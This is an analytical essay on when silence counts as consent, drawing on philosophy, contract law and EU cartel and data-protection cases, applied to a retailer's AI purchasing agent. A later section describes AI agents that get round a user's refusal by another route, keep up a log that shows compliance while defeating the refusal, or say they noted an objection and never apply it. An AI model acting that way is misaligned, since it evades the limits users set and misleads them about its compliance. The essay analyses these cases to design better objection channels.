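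The retailer's notice has the same defect, which would be easy to fix. The AI agent could write on Thursday that it will exclude the suppliers starting Monday at 9 am unless a buyer replies with an objection, and that it will treat silence as approval. A buyer who read that and did nothing would meet the first four conditions. The fifth would depend on how the retailer treats buyers who object.

The buyers also kept using the agent after the rule came in, as the travel agencies kept using E-TURAS. This resembles Locke's example of the traveller whose use of the highway counts as consent, and Simmons thinks such acts prove little. Nearly any act can express consent if a convention gives it that meaning, but Locke treated these acts as consent whatever the person intended. Simmons calls unintentional binding consent "a patent absurdity", since the appeal of basing obligations on consent is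 that nobody takes them on unknowingly or unwillingly. He separates *signs of consent*, which express an intention to consent, from acts that merely *imply consent*, for instance by suggesting that the person would have agreed if asked. A buyer who keeps placing orders through the agent might well have agreed to the rule if asked, but nobody asked them.

Other philosophers give silence and inaction more weight. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, applies ordinary legal reasoning to Locke and treats tacit consent as a reasonable but rebuttable presumption of actual consent. On this reading, the buyer's continued use of the agent is evidence of agreement, which the buyer can rebut with other evidence. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, drops residence as the test and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. That definition depends heavily on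 whether people can dissent safely, so Simmons's last two conditions still matter in another form.

### Why listeners take silence for acceptance

Silence seems to count as agreement much more readily in everyday conversation than in a board meeting. If a colleague says over coffee that the warehouse closes at six and the head buyer says nothing, the colleague will assume that the head buyer doesn't disagree. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg defends this assumption in *Conversational Pressure* (2020), under the name "No Silent Rejection". As Klieber (2024) explains it in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, people in a conversation are entitled by default to expect that someone who was "manifestly silent" after a public assertion has not rejected it. This entitlement lapses when there is reason to think that the silence has another explanation.

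Goldberg's argument builds on the work of Paul Grice, who analysed conversation as a cooperative activity in which people contribute what the exchange requires. A listener who accepts an assertion can cooperate without saying so, but silently rejecting it is uncooperative because it misleads the speaker about whether they agree. Competent speakers know this, so they can expect anyone who disagrees to speak up, and can infer acceptance when nobody does. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, quotes Goldberg as tracing this pressure to object to a wider duty not to expose others to harm recklessly or negligently. The harm here is a false belief about the listener's opinion, and possibly about the subject itself.

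Goldberg also offers evidence that people do read silence this way. According to Klieber, Goldberg found proverbs equating silence with assent in ten languages, and he also cites organisations whose procedures treat a lack of objections as acceptance, and psychological research suggesting that people accept claims by default and have to make an extra effort to reject them.

The principle has three versions. In the weakest, a silent listener has not rejected the assertion. In a stronger one, the listener has accepted it for the purposes of the conversation. In the strongest, the listener believes it, but this version applies only where people are trying to exchange reliable information. Someone who infers from the head buyer's silence that the buyer thought the rule was right needs a principle at least as strong as the last version.

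Applying the principle to a notice raises two further difficulties. The principle covers conversations, and an activity feed is hardly a conversation, since nobody watches the head buyer read the message and fail to answer. The more serious difficulty is that someone can accept an assertion without approving of what it describes. A passenger who hears that the train is cancelled accepts the claim without favouring the cancellation. Similarly, a buyer who silently accepts that the agent will exclude certain suppliers from 2 pm may only believe that it will happen. Simmons's chairman avoided this ambiguity by asking for objections to a proposal.

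### Where a duty to object comes from

The supplier might argue that the head buyer should have spoken up, whatever the silence meant. Lackey (2018) gives the fullest account of such a duty in *The Duty to Object*. She defines an objection as an assertion intended to correct the record, and discusses only objections to what people say. The duty has a moral source and an epistemic (knowledge-related) one. Someone who hears a colleague falsely accused of plagiarism should object because the rumour could ruin a career. Someone who knows that a colleague's data set is inaccurate should mention it even if nothing practical depends on it, because it is good for people to have true beliefs.

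Nobody could object to everything they think false or harmful, since that would take most of their waking hours. Lackey therefore treats the duty to object like the duty to give to charity. Philosophers call charity an *imperfect duty* because people have some freedom over when and how to fulfil it, unlike a *perfect duty* such as keeping a promise. A person's duty to object is weaker if others have already objected effectively and stronger if nobody has. It is also stronger for people with authority or expertise, because others are more likely to listen to them and they usually have less to lose.

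Lackey adds that one person can make only a limited number of effective objections. Colleagues start to see an employee who raises 35 objections as a complainer and stop listening, which would not happen if 35 employees raised one objection each. A buyer who faces 200 notices a day therefore has a legitimate reason to let most of them pass.

In some situations people are not free to choose whether to object. Lackey describes a cancer researcher at a conference who hears a colleague speak hopefully about a treatment protocol that the researcher has tried for three years and found ineffective and often harmful. The researcher has to say so immediately. The same goes for someone who alone knows that a gun is loaded. Professional roles can have a similar effect. A university administrator may choose which bad policies to criticise at other universities but has to speak out about those at her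 own.

If we extend this from assertions to decisions, the head buyer seems to have had a strong duty to object, because supervising the agent was the head buyer's job, replying took a minute, nobody else had objected, and the rule would cost suppliers business. A trainee who read the same notice in their first week had a much weaker duty. A whole team could also fail to object if each of its eight buyers assumed that another would write. The abstract of the published article, *The Duty to Object* (2020), places the duty with communities and other collectives instead of individuals, which would allow the supplier to criticise the buying department even if no single buyer was especially to blame.

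However, a person can break a duty to object without agreeing. If the head buyer disliked the rule but kept quiet out of laziness, the buyer can be blamed for the laziness but did not agree to the rule. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* explains moral complicity in a related way, by a person's failure to deliberate as they should have. On such a view, someone who says nothing about harassment can share the blame for it without having approved of it. A duty to object supports inferring agreement from silence only where people generally fulfil the duty, because only then does silence suggest that they had no objection.

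### People keep quiet for other reasons

Whether people generally do speak up is what divides Goldberg from his critics. Lackey gives five kinds of reason for staying silent while disagreeing:

- People ration their objections, as colleagues do at department meetings when they pick their battles.
- People with little power may find objecting dangerous or useless, as prisoners do with their guards.
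- Temperament and culture differ. In Japanese group decisions, silence can be polite acquiescence or disagreement, and even native speakers may be unsure which.
- Silence has many functions within a single culture, including signalling disfavour.
- People are tired, distracted or busy.

Listeners usually cannot tell which of these reasons explains a person's silence. Lackey admits she hardly knows when members of her own family are preoccupied, let alone everyone else she talks to.

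Goldberg can treat each of these as an exception to the default. His own list of exceptions includes serious consequences for the objector, social settings that call for silence, trivial subjects and oppression. Lackey answers that exceptions should be unusual, but these occur in nearly every conversation. She also thinks that Goldberg's starting point, a conversation in which everyone is in a position to cooperate, leaves out people who cannot easily object.

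Klieber reports that Goldberg answers this kind of criticism by comparing silence with testimony. Many philosophers think that we may believe what people tell us by default, even though a speaker might be wrong for countless reasons. Goldberg also challenges critics to explain, without relying on his principle, the cases in which everyone agrees that a dissenter should speak up. His chapter *Silence Misinterpreted* uses the point about oppression to support his own view. If people had no general entitlement to read silence as acceptance, it would be harder to explain why the powerful so readily mistake the silence of people they intimidate for agreement, and why this wrongs those people.

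Klieber would decide case by case whether a silence conveys acceptance, rejection or something neutral. In *Eloquent Silences*, Alessandra Tanesini goes further and argues that silence used to communicate usually does not express acceptance. One of her examples is a dissident who says nothing when interrogators repeatedly ask for the names of other activists, a silence that no one in the room would take as agreement.

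Silence is good evidence of agreement to the extent that people who disagree would have said so. Suppose 100 buyers read a proposal, 60 like it and 40 dislike it, and nobody who likes it replies. If 20 of the 40 object, 80 buyers stay silent, and 75% of them are in favour. If only four object, 96 stay silent, and 62.5% of them are in favour, which is barely more than the 60% among all 100 buyers.

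This favours Lackey's and Klieber's views over a single default for all conversations, since the share of dissenters who speak must vary widely between a board meeting and a busy feed. Simmons's conditions also matter to someone who cares only about evidence. A clear deadline and a safe, easy way to object make dissenters more likely to speak, so silence becomes stronger evidence of agreement.

### Offers that nobody answers

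Contract law starts close to Lackey's position. In the English case *Felthouse v. Bindley* (1862), Paul Felthouse offered his nephew John £30 15s for a horse and wrote that if he heard no more, he would consider the horse his. John did not reply, but he told William Bindley, the auctioneer selling his farm stock, to keep the horse out of the sale. Bindley sold it by mistake. The uncle sued him and lost, because the horse had never become his. He had no right to force his nephew to choose between writing a refusal and losing the horse.

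The judges accepted that John wanted to sell, and the instruction to the auctioneer was good evidence of it. The uncle still lost, because John had not communicated his acceptance to him and a person who makes an offer cannot impose a duty to answer it.

American law has a similar starting point with more openings. Under § 69 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), silence operates as acceptance in three main situations:

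- the recipient takes the benefit of services that they had a reasonable opportunity to refuse, with reason to know that the other side expected payment;
- the offeror has indicated that silence will do, and the recipient stays silent *intending* to accept;
- previous dealings or other circumstances make it reasonable to expect the recipient to say so if they do not want to accept.

John Felthouse might well have had a contract with his uncle under the second exception. The third exception comes closest to a duty to object, and it depends on the relationship between the parties. Suppose the provider of the retailer's AI agent writes that it will add a forecasting module for €500 a month unless it hears otherwise. If this is the first such message, the retailer can normally ignore it. If the two companies have added modules this way for three years, and the retailer has written back whenever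 it did not want one, the provider has a much better case for treating silence as agreement.

### Directors and bank customers

Company law reverses the usual rule for directors and treats their silence as assent. Many US states base their company law on the Model Business Corporation Act. Under § 8.24(d) of that Act, a director who is present when the board acts counts as having assented, even if they privately disagreed, unless they object at the outset to holding the meeting or put a dissent or abstention on record in one of the prescribed ways.

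Treating silence as agreement is fairer to a director than to a guest at a dinner party, because directors have accepted a job that involves deciding things for other people. They can ask questions, they know that the board is about to act, and recording a dissent is a small burden compared with what shareholders or creditors may lose. Without the rule, a director could stay silent during a risky decision, take credit if it succeeded and claim to have opposed it if it failed. Assent does not in itself make a director liable for a bad decision, since the claimant usually has to show a breach of the director's duties too, but the rule stops directors from using their silence to avoid the question of liability.

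Section 4-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code requires a bank customer who receives a statement to examine it with reasonable promptness and tell the bank about any forged signatures or altered cheques they should have discovered. The Code is a set of model rules that US states have adopted with variations.

Suppose a forger uses a stolen chequebook to take $400 from the retailer's account in January. The retailer receives the statement on 1 February and does not look at it. In April the same forger takes another $10,000. The retailer can still claim the first $400 unless the bank proves that the delay in reporting caused it a loss. But the retailer may lose its claim to the $10,000, because the bank paid those cheques in good faith after the retailer's time to examine the statement and report the first forgery (a reasonable period of at most 30 days) had passed.

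The retailer and the bank share the loss, according to how much each contributed to it, if the retailer proves that the bank's carelessness in paying the April cheques contributed substantially to the loss. The bank may have been careless, for example, if the signature looked nothing like the real one. If the bank did not pay in good faith, it cannot rely on the retailer's silence. After a year, a customer who has not reported a forged signature loses the claim even if the bank was careless.

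The retailer loses a claim because it was in the best position to notice that something was wrong, and an early report might have stopped the forger. It did not agree to the forgeries. Section 4-406 is therefore a better model than tacit consent for many disputes about unread or unanswered notices. A court can make the recipient bear part of a loss they could have prevented, and reduce that part if the sender was also careless, without pretending that the recipient agreed to it.

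### Szpunar on discount caps and pre-ticked boxes

EU data protection law goes further than contract law in protecting people who do nothing. In September 2013, the German company Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry form had two checkboxes. Participants had to tick the first, which allowed sponsors to contact them with offers. Planet49 had already ticked the second, which allowed it to place cookies on their devices. These are small files stored through the browser, used here to track what people looked at on advertisers' sites. Participants could untick the second box and still enter, but nobody told them so. A federation of German consumer organisations sued Planet49.

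Szpunar (2019), in *Planet49 GmbH v Bundesverband der Verbraucherzentralen und Verbraucherverbände*, advised the Court of Justice that leaving a pre-ticked box for cookies in place was not valid consent. EU law requires an indication of the person's wishes, which Szpunar took to mean an action. A participant who left the tick in place might have read the text and agreed, or might never have read it, and it was "virtually impossible" to determine which. He also rejected Planet49's argument that participants consented when they clicked the button to enter the lottery, because he considered entering a lottery and accepting cookies to be two decisions that one click could not express. The Court agreed in October 2019 that the pre-ticked box did not produce valid consent.

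Four years earlier, the same Advocate General had been willing to infer a travel agency's agreement from its failure to answer a message. The two opinions are compatible, mainly because consent had a different function in each case. In *Planet49*, consent would have allowed the company to do something to the participant that the law otherwise prohibited, and the company had ticked the box itself. In *Eturas*, the question was whether competing businesses had coordinated at their customers' expense. If silence could never count as agreement, firms could avoid the ban on cartels by leaving such messages unanswered.

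The legal definitions reflect this difference. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires consent to be a "clear affirmative action", and a recital to the regulation excludes silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity. Even a participant who said they had read every word and were happy to leave the box ticked would therefore not have consented in the legal sense. A concerted practice has no such formal requirement. In his *Eturas* opinion, Szpunar warned against rigid rules on the form of a consensus, since the concept is meant to cover informal cooperation.

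Lawmakers make these choices and can change them. Szpunar recounts that until a 2009 amendment, EU law on cookies only required websites to inform users and offer them a chance to refuse. Under that rule, a user's silence was enough to allow cookies.

Some tension remains between Szpunar's positions on awareness. He would not assume that a lottery player had read a text on the screen, but his test in *Eturas*, which the Court did not adopt, presumed that a careful business reads its messages. One possible defence is that businesses, unlike lottery players, have professional reasons to read messages about their tools.

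### Why cartel law penalises silence

According to the Court, a company's silence both encourages a cartel and hides it. Suppose five competitors meet and one proposes a price increase. Each is afraid to raise prices alone and lose customers to the others. If the other four say nothing, everyone leaves more confident that the others will go along, and nobody outside the room finds out. If one company openly refused, the plan would be riskier for the rest, and a report to the authorities would probably end it.

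The argument about encouragement is weaker for the E-TURAS mailbox than for a meeting. No agency could see whether another had opened the message, and competitors would not necessarily hear of an agency's protest to the administrator. They could therefore infer very little from an agency's silence. That silence may have reassured Eturas, which could keep the cap without trouble. The agencies could infer from the message itself that the cap would restrain everyone who used the system. The argument about concealment is as strong as in a meeting, because any agency that knew about the cap could have reported it, as one did.

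Several scholars and Advocates General have asked whether silence of this kind amounts to coordination at all. They ask whether coordination requires *reciprocity*, meaning that each company gives the others something, such as information or a promise, or whether a single message met with silence can be enough. BECCLE, a competition-law research centre at the University of Bergen, reviewed the earlier opinions before the Court ruled in *Eturas*. In *Wood Pulp*, Advocate General Darmon had written that communication between companies must go in both directions. Advocate General Cosmas saw no need for reciprocity in *Anic* and asked instead whether the companies had concerted their conduct. Advocate General Kokott also departed from Darmon's view in *T-Mobile*.

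Szpunar tried to keep the reciprocity requirement while loosening it. He wrote that a concerted practice needs a consensus and so implies reciprocity, but that "reciprocity should equally encompass tacit approval". Whether silence amounts to approval depends on the context of the communication. BECCLE observed that this makes reciprocity a feature of the consensus and no longer of the communication, and supported the result. It expected that one-sided messages would rarely reduce uncertainty between competitors enough to matter.

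If silence can satisfy a requirement of reciprocity, the requirement excludes little, because anyone who receives a message and does not answer it appears to meet it. A court then has to rely entirely on the context to distinguish approval from indifference.

Jablonskis (2022), in *Concerted Practices*, argues that the courts have gradually widened what counts as passive participation. In *Anic* (1999), the Court held a relatively small petrochemical firm fully liable for a cartel without evidence that it had carried out the plan. The presumption that companies act on what they learn from competitors covered even passive participants. In *T-Mobile* (2009), a single meeting between five Dutch mobile operators was enough for this presumption to apply. In *Eturas*, a message was enough, without a meeting. Jablonskis objects that a company cannot control what others tell it or forget it afterwards,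 so the presumption is almost impossible to rebut. He cites Abenhaïm (2016), who counted 46 cases that mention the defence of public distancing. Companies relied on it in ten of them, and it succeeded in none.

Jablonskis concludes from this that a company is now liable merely for learning of a plan, unless it publicly distances itself or goes to the authorities. That overstates *Eturas*, since systematic discounts above the cap were also a defence. TopTravel also won in Lithuania, in the year of Abenhaïm's count, by objecting and leaving. But his criticism identifies a real burden. A company has to do something about a message it did not ask for, and whoever proposes the infringement decides when the message arrives and what it contains. In *Felthouse*, the judges refused to give the uncle that power over his nephew.

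### What separates the two groups of rules

| Area of law | Who is silent | Effect of silence | Whom the rule mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Recipient of an offer | Normally none | The silent person |
| Data protection | Internet user | No consent | The silent person |
| Company law | Director at a board meeting | Counts as assent | The company, its shareholders and creditors |
| Banking | Customer who received a statement | May lose claims over forgeries | The bank, and anyone who bears later losses |
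| Cartels | Company that knows of the plan | Can support a finding of participation | Customers and competition |

The feature in the last column explains more than any other. Judges are unwilling to let a sender gain a right from the recipient's silence, as Felthouse and Planet49 wanted to do. They are much more willing to hold silence against someone when it lets harm to outsiders continue. The bank statement is an exception, since the bank sends it and benefits when the customer says nothing. But legislators, not the bank, wrote that rule, and the bank bears more of the loss if it was careless.

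Role and expertise make it fairer to expect an answer. A director has agreed to supervise a company and a travel agency is in the business of selling tours, whereas someone entering a lottery has taken on no task. Expertise also makes silence more informative, because a professional is more likely to see what is wrong with a proposal and know how to say so. But expertise is a less reliable guide to duties than role. John Felthouse, for example, presumably knew a lot about horses but had no duty to reply to his uncle.

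Ease of objecting is also not enough to make silence count as agreement. Unticking a box takes a second, but under EU law a participant who leaves a pre-ticked box alone has not consented. Difficulty of objecting is a more reliable sign that silence is not agreement. If an employee would lose their job for objecting, their silence is poor evidence of agreement, and blaming them for it is hard to justify unless the harm to others is grave.

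In the retailer's case, these features could reasonably lead a court to hold the head buyer's silence against the retailer in the excluded supplier's claim but give it little weight in a claim by the provider of the AI agent. The supplier is an outsider who suffers a loss, and the head buyer has a supervisory role and an easy way to object, so their relationship somewhat resembles that between a creditor and a director. The provider has a weaker argument that the silence shows the retailer approved the rule, because it supplied the system that wrote the notice and would be using the lack of a reply for its own benefit, as the uncle did.

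## What counts as an objection

If the head buyer disliked the supplier exclusion, they could have told the other buyers, written to the person who administers the AI agent, reported the rule to a regulator, kept ordering from the excluded suppliers by hand, or stopped using the agent. All of these suggest disagreement, but they reach different people, and some have other explanations, since a buyer may stop using the agent because it is slow.

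European cartel law has unusually detailed rules on what counts as an objection, because companies accused of joining a cartel often reply that they never agreed with it or had already left.

### Telling the other participants

Companies usually leave a cartel by "public distancing". Despite the name, a company has to inform the other participants, not the general public, as Noerr's *Court of Justice clarifies the criteria for a cartel termination* explains. Courts judge whether the distancing succeeded largely by how the other participants understood the company's conduct. A reservation that the company keeps to itself does not discourage them.

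The French oil company Total relied on much less explicit gestures. Producers of paraffin wax fixed prices at what they called "technical meetings". The European Commission fined Total France about €128 million for taking part from 1992 to 2005, and the EU's General Court later cut the fine to about €125 million. Total France claimed that it had dropped out for a year in 2000 and permanently in May 2004.

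At a meeting in May 2000, the other producers accused Total France of selling too cheaply, and its representative stormed out. The company missed the next three meetings and then sent someone else. The Commission took the representative's anger as a sign of dissatisfaction with the deal, not of an intention to leave it. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 17 September 2015* (*Total Marketing Services*) left the finding against Total in place. The judges noted that the representative had walked out for personal reasons and that the company had come back. By the same logic, a buyer who answers the AI agent's notice with "30 days is ridiculous, make it 14" has criticised the rule but not rejected the idea of excluding suppliers.

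Total left more quietly the second time, missing the last three meetings before the Commission's inspectors arrived in April 2005. In November 2004 its representative had e-mailed a colleague to cancel a trip to Vienna "in view of the objective of the meeting". The Court of Justice agreed with the General Court that this e-mail did not count as public distancing, because the company never sent it to the other producers.

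The Court of Justice rejected the General Court's holding that a company can leave a cartel *only* by distancing itself publicly. A company that attended a collusive meeting has to distance itself to show that it did not share the meeting's purpose. But if a company has stopped attending, its failure to distance itself is only one piece of evidence among others. If it has missed several meetings over a significant period, the Commission needs other evidence that it was still taking part. Total still lost, because its representative had at first confirmed attendance at the November meeting, and the organiser, Sasol, had reserved a hotel room for the representative in February.

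The same case shows how erratic a test based on other people's perceptions can be. The Commission accepted that another producer, Repsol, had left the cartel in August 2004, although Repsol had not publicly distanced itself either. Both companies received the same invitation to the November meeting. According to the Commission, the difference was that the invitation mentioned a room for Total's representative but none for Repsol's. The Court of Justice found that the General Court had treated the two companies unequally, but this did not help Total, because a mistake in Repsol's favour did not entitle Total to the same treatment. A company has little control over which hotel rooms an organiser books, but a clear letter to the other producers would have made the bookings irrelevant.

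Four months later the Court confirmed that distancing is a question of fact. Toshiba had appealed against a €13.2 million fine for an unwritten agreement under which Japanese and European producers of power transformers stayed out of each other's home markets. It argued that it had distanced itself at one of the meetings. According to Lexgo, the Court held that judges must weigh the circumstances of each case. Toshiba was present when the participants confirmed the terms of the agreement, and it was doubtful whether it had stopped taking part afterwards.

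Bad relations with the group do not amount to an objection either. Lexxion's *2019:966 Silec Cable and General Cable v Commission* reproduces the main passages of a judgment about a cartel in power cables. Silec attended no cartel meetings in the period at issue, and the other members distrusted it and repeatedly complained that it was disloyal. But in November 2006, a competitor's employee asked Silec for "instructions" on a quote, and a Silec employee replied that they would come on Monday, copying in the cartel's European coordinator. The Court repeated the distinction from *Total Marketing Services* and upheld the finding against Silec, because the Commission had relied on these e-mails as well as on Silec's failure to distance itself from the cartel.

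If the head buyer e-mails a friend on the same day saying "this rule is a mistake", the e-mail is good evidence that the buyer disagreed with the exclusion, but almost no evidence that the buyer did anything to stop a rule that was taking business away from suppliers. Cartel law requires outward opposition because it deals mainly with whether someone acted to stop the conduct.

### Telling the administrator

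In *Eturas*, decided the day after *Toshiba*, the travel agencies could not distance themselves in the usual way. As the law firm Steptoe observed, they had no list of recipients and could not click "reply all". The Court was therefore willing to accept an objection to the administrator instead (paragraphs 46 to 49 of the judgment, on EU Law Radar).

Advocate General Szpunar had proposed a more demanding standard. According to Jones Day's summary of his opinion, an agency should at least inform the administrator and any other agencies it could identify. It might also have to tell its customers through its website and, if none of this worked, report the matter to the authorities. It would have to act promptly, or at least within a reasonable time. Jones Day considered telling customers unnecessary and pointed out that companies have no general duty to report every infringement they discover.

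Heinemann and Gebicka, by contrast, thought the Court asked for too little. An objection to the administrator never reaches the other agencies, so they have no reason to doubt that everyone is keeping to the cap. The two argued that if an agency cannot identify the other recipients, it should at least tell its own customers that it does not observe the cap.

Their criticism is convincing on encouragement. Eturas could have filed away an agency's protest and left the cap in place, changing nothing for competitors or customers. An announcement on the agency's website would have reached both. The Competition Council also pointed out that E-TURAS was easy to recognise on the agencies' websites, so an agency could have found at least some of the other users, even without knowing which ones had received the message.

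But the Court's rule is easier for a small business to follow. The administrator is the one person every user can reach, and can also remove the cap. If the administrator ignores a clear objection, it seems fairer to hold that against the administrator than against the agency that objected.

### Reporting and leaving

Reporting an arrangement to the authorities does more than any other response to end its secrecy. The Competition Council gave immunity to the agency that reported the discount cap, thereby treating it as a participant excused from paying. But under the Court's ruling, reporting can show that an agency did not participate. Heinemann and Gebicka concluded that a company that reports in time needs no immunity because it did nothing wrong, and that the next company to come forward should then be able to claim full immunity. Timing may explain why the Council treated the agency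 as a participant. The Council opened its investigation in 2010, months after the cap came in, and an agency that reports after going along with a cap for months has a weaker claim that it never took part.

Neither Szpunar nor Heinemann and Gebicka would have required an agency to stop using E-TURAS. They are right, because leaving is hard on a business that has no alternative, and leaving without explanation is ambiguous. Total's absence from three meetings might have meant that it had left the cartel, or that it expected to keep profiting from what it had learned at dozens of earlier meetings. If the retailer cancels its subscription to the AI agent, the provider may conclude that the price was too high. TopTravel avoided this ambiguity by objecting to the cap as well as ending its contract.

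### Acting against the measure

An agency could also rebut the case against it by showing that it systematically gave discounts above 3%. Szpunar had rejected this defence. Wolters Kluwer's *Inadvertent collusion in e-commerce* reports that he thought such discounts would be hard to distinguish from mere cheating on the cartel's other members without public opposition.

Suppose a package tour costs €1,000. Agencies that keep to the 3% discount cap charge at least €970. An agency that quietly gives a 5% discount charges €950 and wins customers from them. Its conduct contradicts the plan, but it has reason to want the plan to continue because its advantage depends on the others keeping to the cap. It has not discouraged them from doing so or made the cap easier to discover.

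The Court's more generous approach reflects the requirement of conduct on the market. The cheating agency's customers paid €20 less than the cap would have allowed, so the agency did not do to them what the law is meant to prevent. Heinemann and Gebicka accepted this result but would have reached it more directly. In their view, an agency that ignores the cap has not engaged in the relevant conduct, so a court need not ask what caused it.

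Contrary conduct is therefore a good defence against the accusation of carrying out a measure, but a poor one against the accusation of letting it continue. The difference is small for a travel agency, which makes only its own sales, but much larger for someone whose job is to supervise a measure that applies to everybody.

### Withdrawal in US conspiracy law

American courts face a similar problem when a member of a criminal conspiracy claims to have withdrawn from it. In *United States v. U.S. Gypsum* (1978), prosecutors accused plasterboard makers of fixing prices. The trial judge told the jury that a defendant could withdraw only by notifying every other member or by disclosing the scheme to law enforcement. The Supreme Court held that this was too narrow, because a defendant can also withdraw by acting against the aim of the conspiracy and communicating this in a way reasonably calculated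 to reach the other members.

This test falls between Szpunar's position and the Court of Justice's. An agency that advertised a 5% discount on its homepage would probably have met it, because competitors could see the advertisement, but one that gave 5% only to customers who telephoned probably would not have. The test separates open defiance from cheating without requiring a formal letter.

The Supreme Court unanimously held in *Smith v. United States* (2013) that defendants have to prove they withdrew from a conspiracy. Calvin Smith had spent the last six years of a drug conspiracy in prison. If he had withdrawn by then, the prosecution had come too late, and he argued that the government had to prove he had not. The Court disagreed partly because withdrawal does not contradict any element of the crime. It also reasoned that defendants know best what they did to leave, whereas prosecutors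 would have to prove that something never happened. Inactivity alone did not count as withdrawal. Even a successful withdrawal only protects a defendant from responsibility for what the others do afterwards, not from responsibility for having joined.

In *Eturas* too, an agency that knew about the cap had to produce evidence that it had objected. The two systems differ more over people who quietly stop taking part. Under *Smith*, someone who joined a conspiracy remains in it until they prove that they actively withdrew. Under *Total Marketing Services*, a long absence can require the Commission to find new evidence.

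The European approach suits AI agents better. Suppose a buyer gives the retailer's agent a *standing rule*, an instruction that lets it carry out a class of actions without asking each time. The buyer moves to another department, and two years later the agent is still following the rule. The rule is good evidence of what the buyer wanted when they gave it, but the retailer should need more than the lack of a cancellation to show that the buyer still wants it.

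The reasoning about evidence in *Smith* can also favor the person who objects. Smith knew what he had done to leave the conspiracy, but a buyer who clicked "object" may have no proof of it, because the provider or the retailer keeps the log. The party that controls the log should have to produce it, as with records of who opened a notice.

### Objecting to an AI agent

The travel agencies could write to an administrator, a person who could have lifted the cap. If a buyer types "don't exclude the flower growers" into the purchasing agent's chat window, it is less clear who has received the objection. The agent may reply that it has noted the instruction, then tell no one and not apply it after the session ends. The buyer would reasonably believe they had objected.

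The message should count in full as evidence of disagreement if the buyer used a channel that the retailer provided, because the buyer cannot know where messages go from there. But a message that reaches nobody with authority over the rule will not help the suppliers, and whoever set up the channel is responsible for that failure.

An objection to an AI agent may also stop one action without stopping the plan behind it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 18 software practitioners, describes one such case. A participant was using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the participant felt that it had worked around the refusals.

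One participant in the study tried to set a limit on an agent, and could not tell whether the new route the agent then found respected that limit. This was the only account of its kind in the study, and it does not prove that the agent broke a rule. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents look for alternative routes by design. Users often want this, for instance when an agent finds a way to finish a task without opening a sensitive file.

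The researchers recommend that software let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. In their example, a user could forbid an agent to read a password file, or forbid it to do anything that requires the password. A similar case in purchasing is a buyer who refuses an agent's request to delete a flower grower from the list of approved suppliers. The agent keeps the grower on the list but ranks it last in every comparison, so the grower gets no more orders, even though the log shows that the agent complied with the refusal.

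If the grower complains, the retailer should not be able to claim that the buyer accepted the ranking. But the refusal does not clearly show that the buyer opposed the ranking, since the buyer may have wanted to keep the grower as a reserve. The agent could have settled the matter in a few seconds by asking, when the buyer refused, whether the buyer objected to the deletion or to giving the grower less business.

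A buyer might also override the agent by hand, placing an order with the excluded grower and saying nothing. This resembles the discount above 3%, and is good evidence that the buyer did not go along with the exclusion for that order. An ordinary buyer who deals only with flowers may not have to do much more. But the exclusion remains in force for every other supplier and every other buyer, and the head buyer, who can change the rule for everyone, should not get the same credit for ordering from one favoured grower. The override proves that the head buyer knew about the rule and thought it wrong in at least one case, which makes leaving it in place harder to excuse.

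Software can turn such overrides into objections. When a buyer places an order that the rule would have blocked, the agent can ask whether the buyer is making an exception or disagrees with the rule, and send any disagreement to the person in charge of the rule.

### A minimal objection channel

The improved notice in the previous section gives buyers enough time to object, from Thursday to Monday. But they need to know more before their silence can count for much as consent.

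| Element | Minimum | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | A named person who can change the rule | The objection stays with the agent, or with someone who has no authority |
| Deadline | Enough time to read and reply before the rule starts, and a way to object later | As with E-TURAS, the measure takes effect before most users have seen it |
| Effect | A statement of what an objection stops, including other routes to the same result | The agent drops one action and reaches the same result by another |
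| Record | A dated copy of the objection and the rule, which the objector can keep | Only the provider or the deployer can prove what happened |
| Protection | No penalty for objecting, and a route that avoids the objector's own manager | People who disagree keep quiet out of fear |

The effect of an objection is the hardest element to settle. If any objection suspends the rule for everyone, one buyer out of eight can block it indefinitely. Suspending it only for the objector's own orders would let any buyer opt out by filing an objection. A reasonable compromise is to suspend the rule for everyone for a short, fixed period, perhaps one working day, in which the named recipient has to decide. Urgent measures need an exception. If the agent blocks payments because a fraudster seems to have changed a supplier's bank details, the block should start at once, and an objection should lead to a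 quick review.

The recipient may reject the objection and keep the rule. That puts the recipient's own endorsement explicitly on record, but it doesn't mean the objector has endorsed the rule. The objector also should not have to stop using the agent to prove that the objection was sincere, just as Szpunar did not expect the travel agencies to leave E-TURAS. But later conduct can undo an objection. Total's return to the meetings in 2001 counted against it. Similarly, if a buyer objects to an exclusion in March, then asks the agent in May to extend it to another group of suppliers, the buyer can hardly rely on the March message.

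Protection from reprisals has to cover unintended penalties as well as deliberate punishment by managers. If a dashboard ranks buyers by how quickly they clear the agent's requests, each objection lowers the objector's score. The retailer would have to leave objections out of such figures. It may also have to keep objectors' names confidential, which seems to conflict with the idea behind public distancing. The retailer can easily reconcile the two by having the agent tell the other buyers that someone has objected, and why, without naming the person. The other buyers then know that the rule is contested and can stop treating each other's silence as agreement.

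An objection sent through the channel should also include a sentence on what is wrong with the rule. Otherwise a cautious buyer could set up a filter that answers every notice with "I object". The filter would send the same reply to rules the buyer liked, so its messages would reveal no more about the buyer's opinion than silence does, and the person reading them would soon stop paying attention.

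## How the design of a default affects whether people resist it

An objection channel helps only buyers who consider objecting. Most people leave most settings unchanged, and research on decision-making offers three main explanations. Changing a setting takes effort. People also tend to treat a default as a recommendation, because they assume whoever chose it had a reason. And once a setting is in place, they judge the alternatives by what they would have to give up, and they usually weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

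All three could keep the head buyer from lifting the 30-day rule. The buyer would have to find the right settings page and work out what else depends on the rule. The buyer may also assume that the AI agent analysed the retailer's payment data before proposing the rule. And after a month, the retailer has got used to paying its suppliers later, so lifting the rule would feel like giving up cash.

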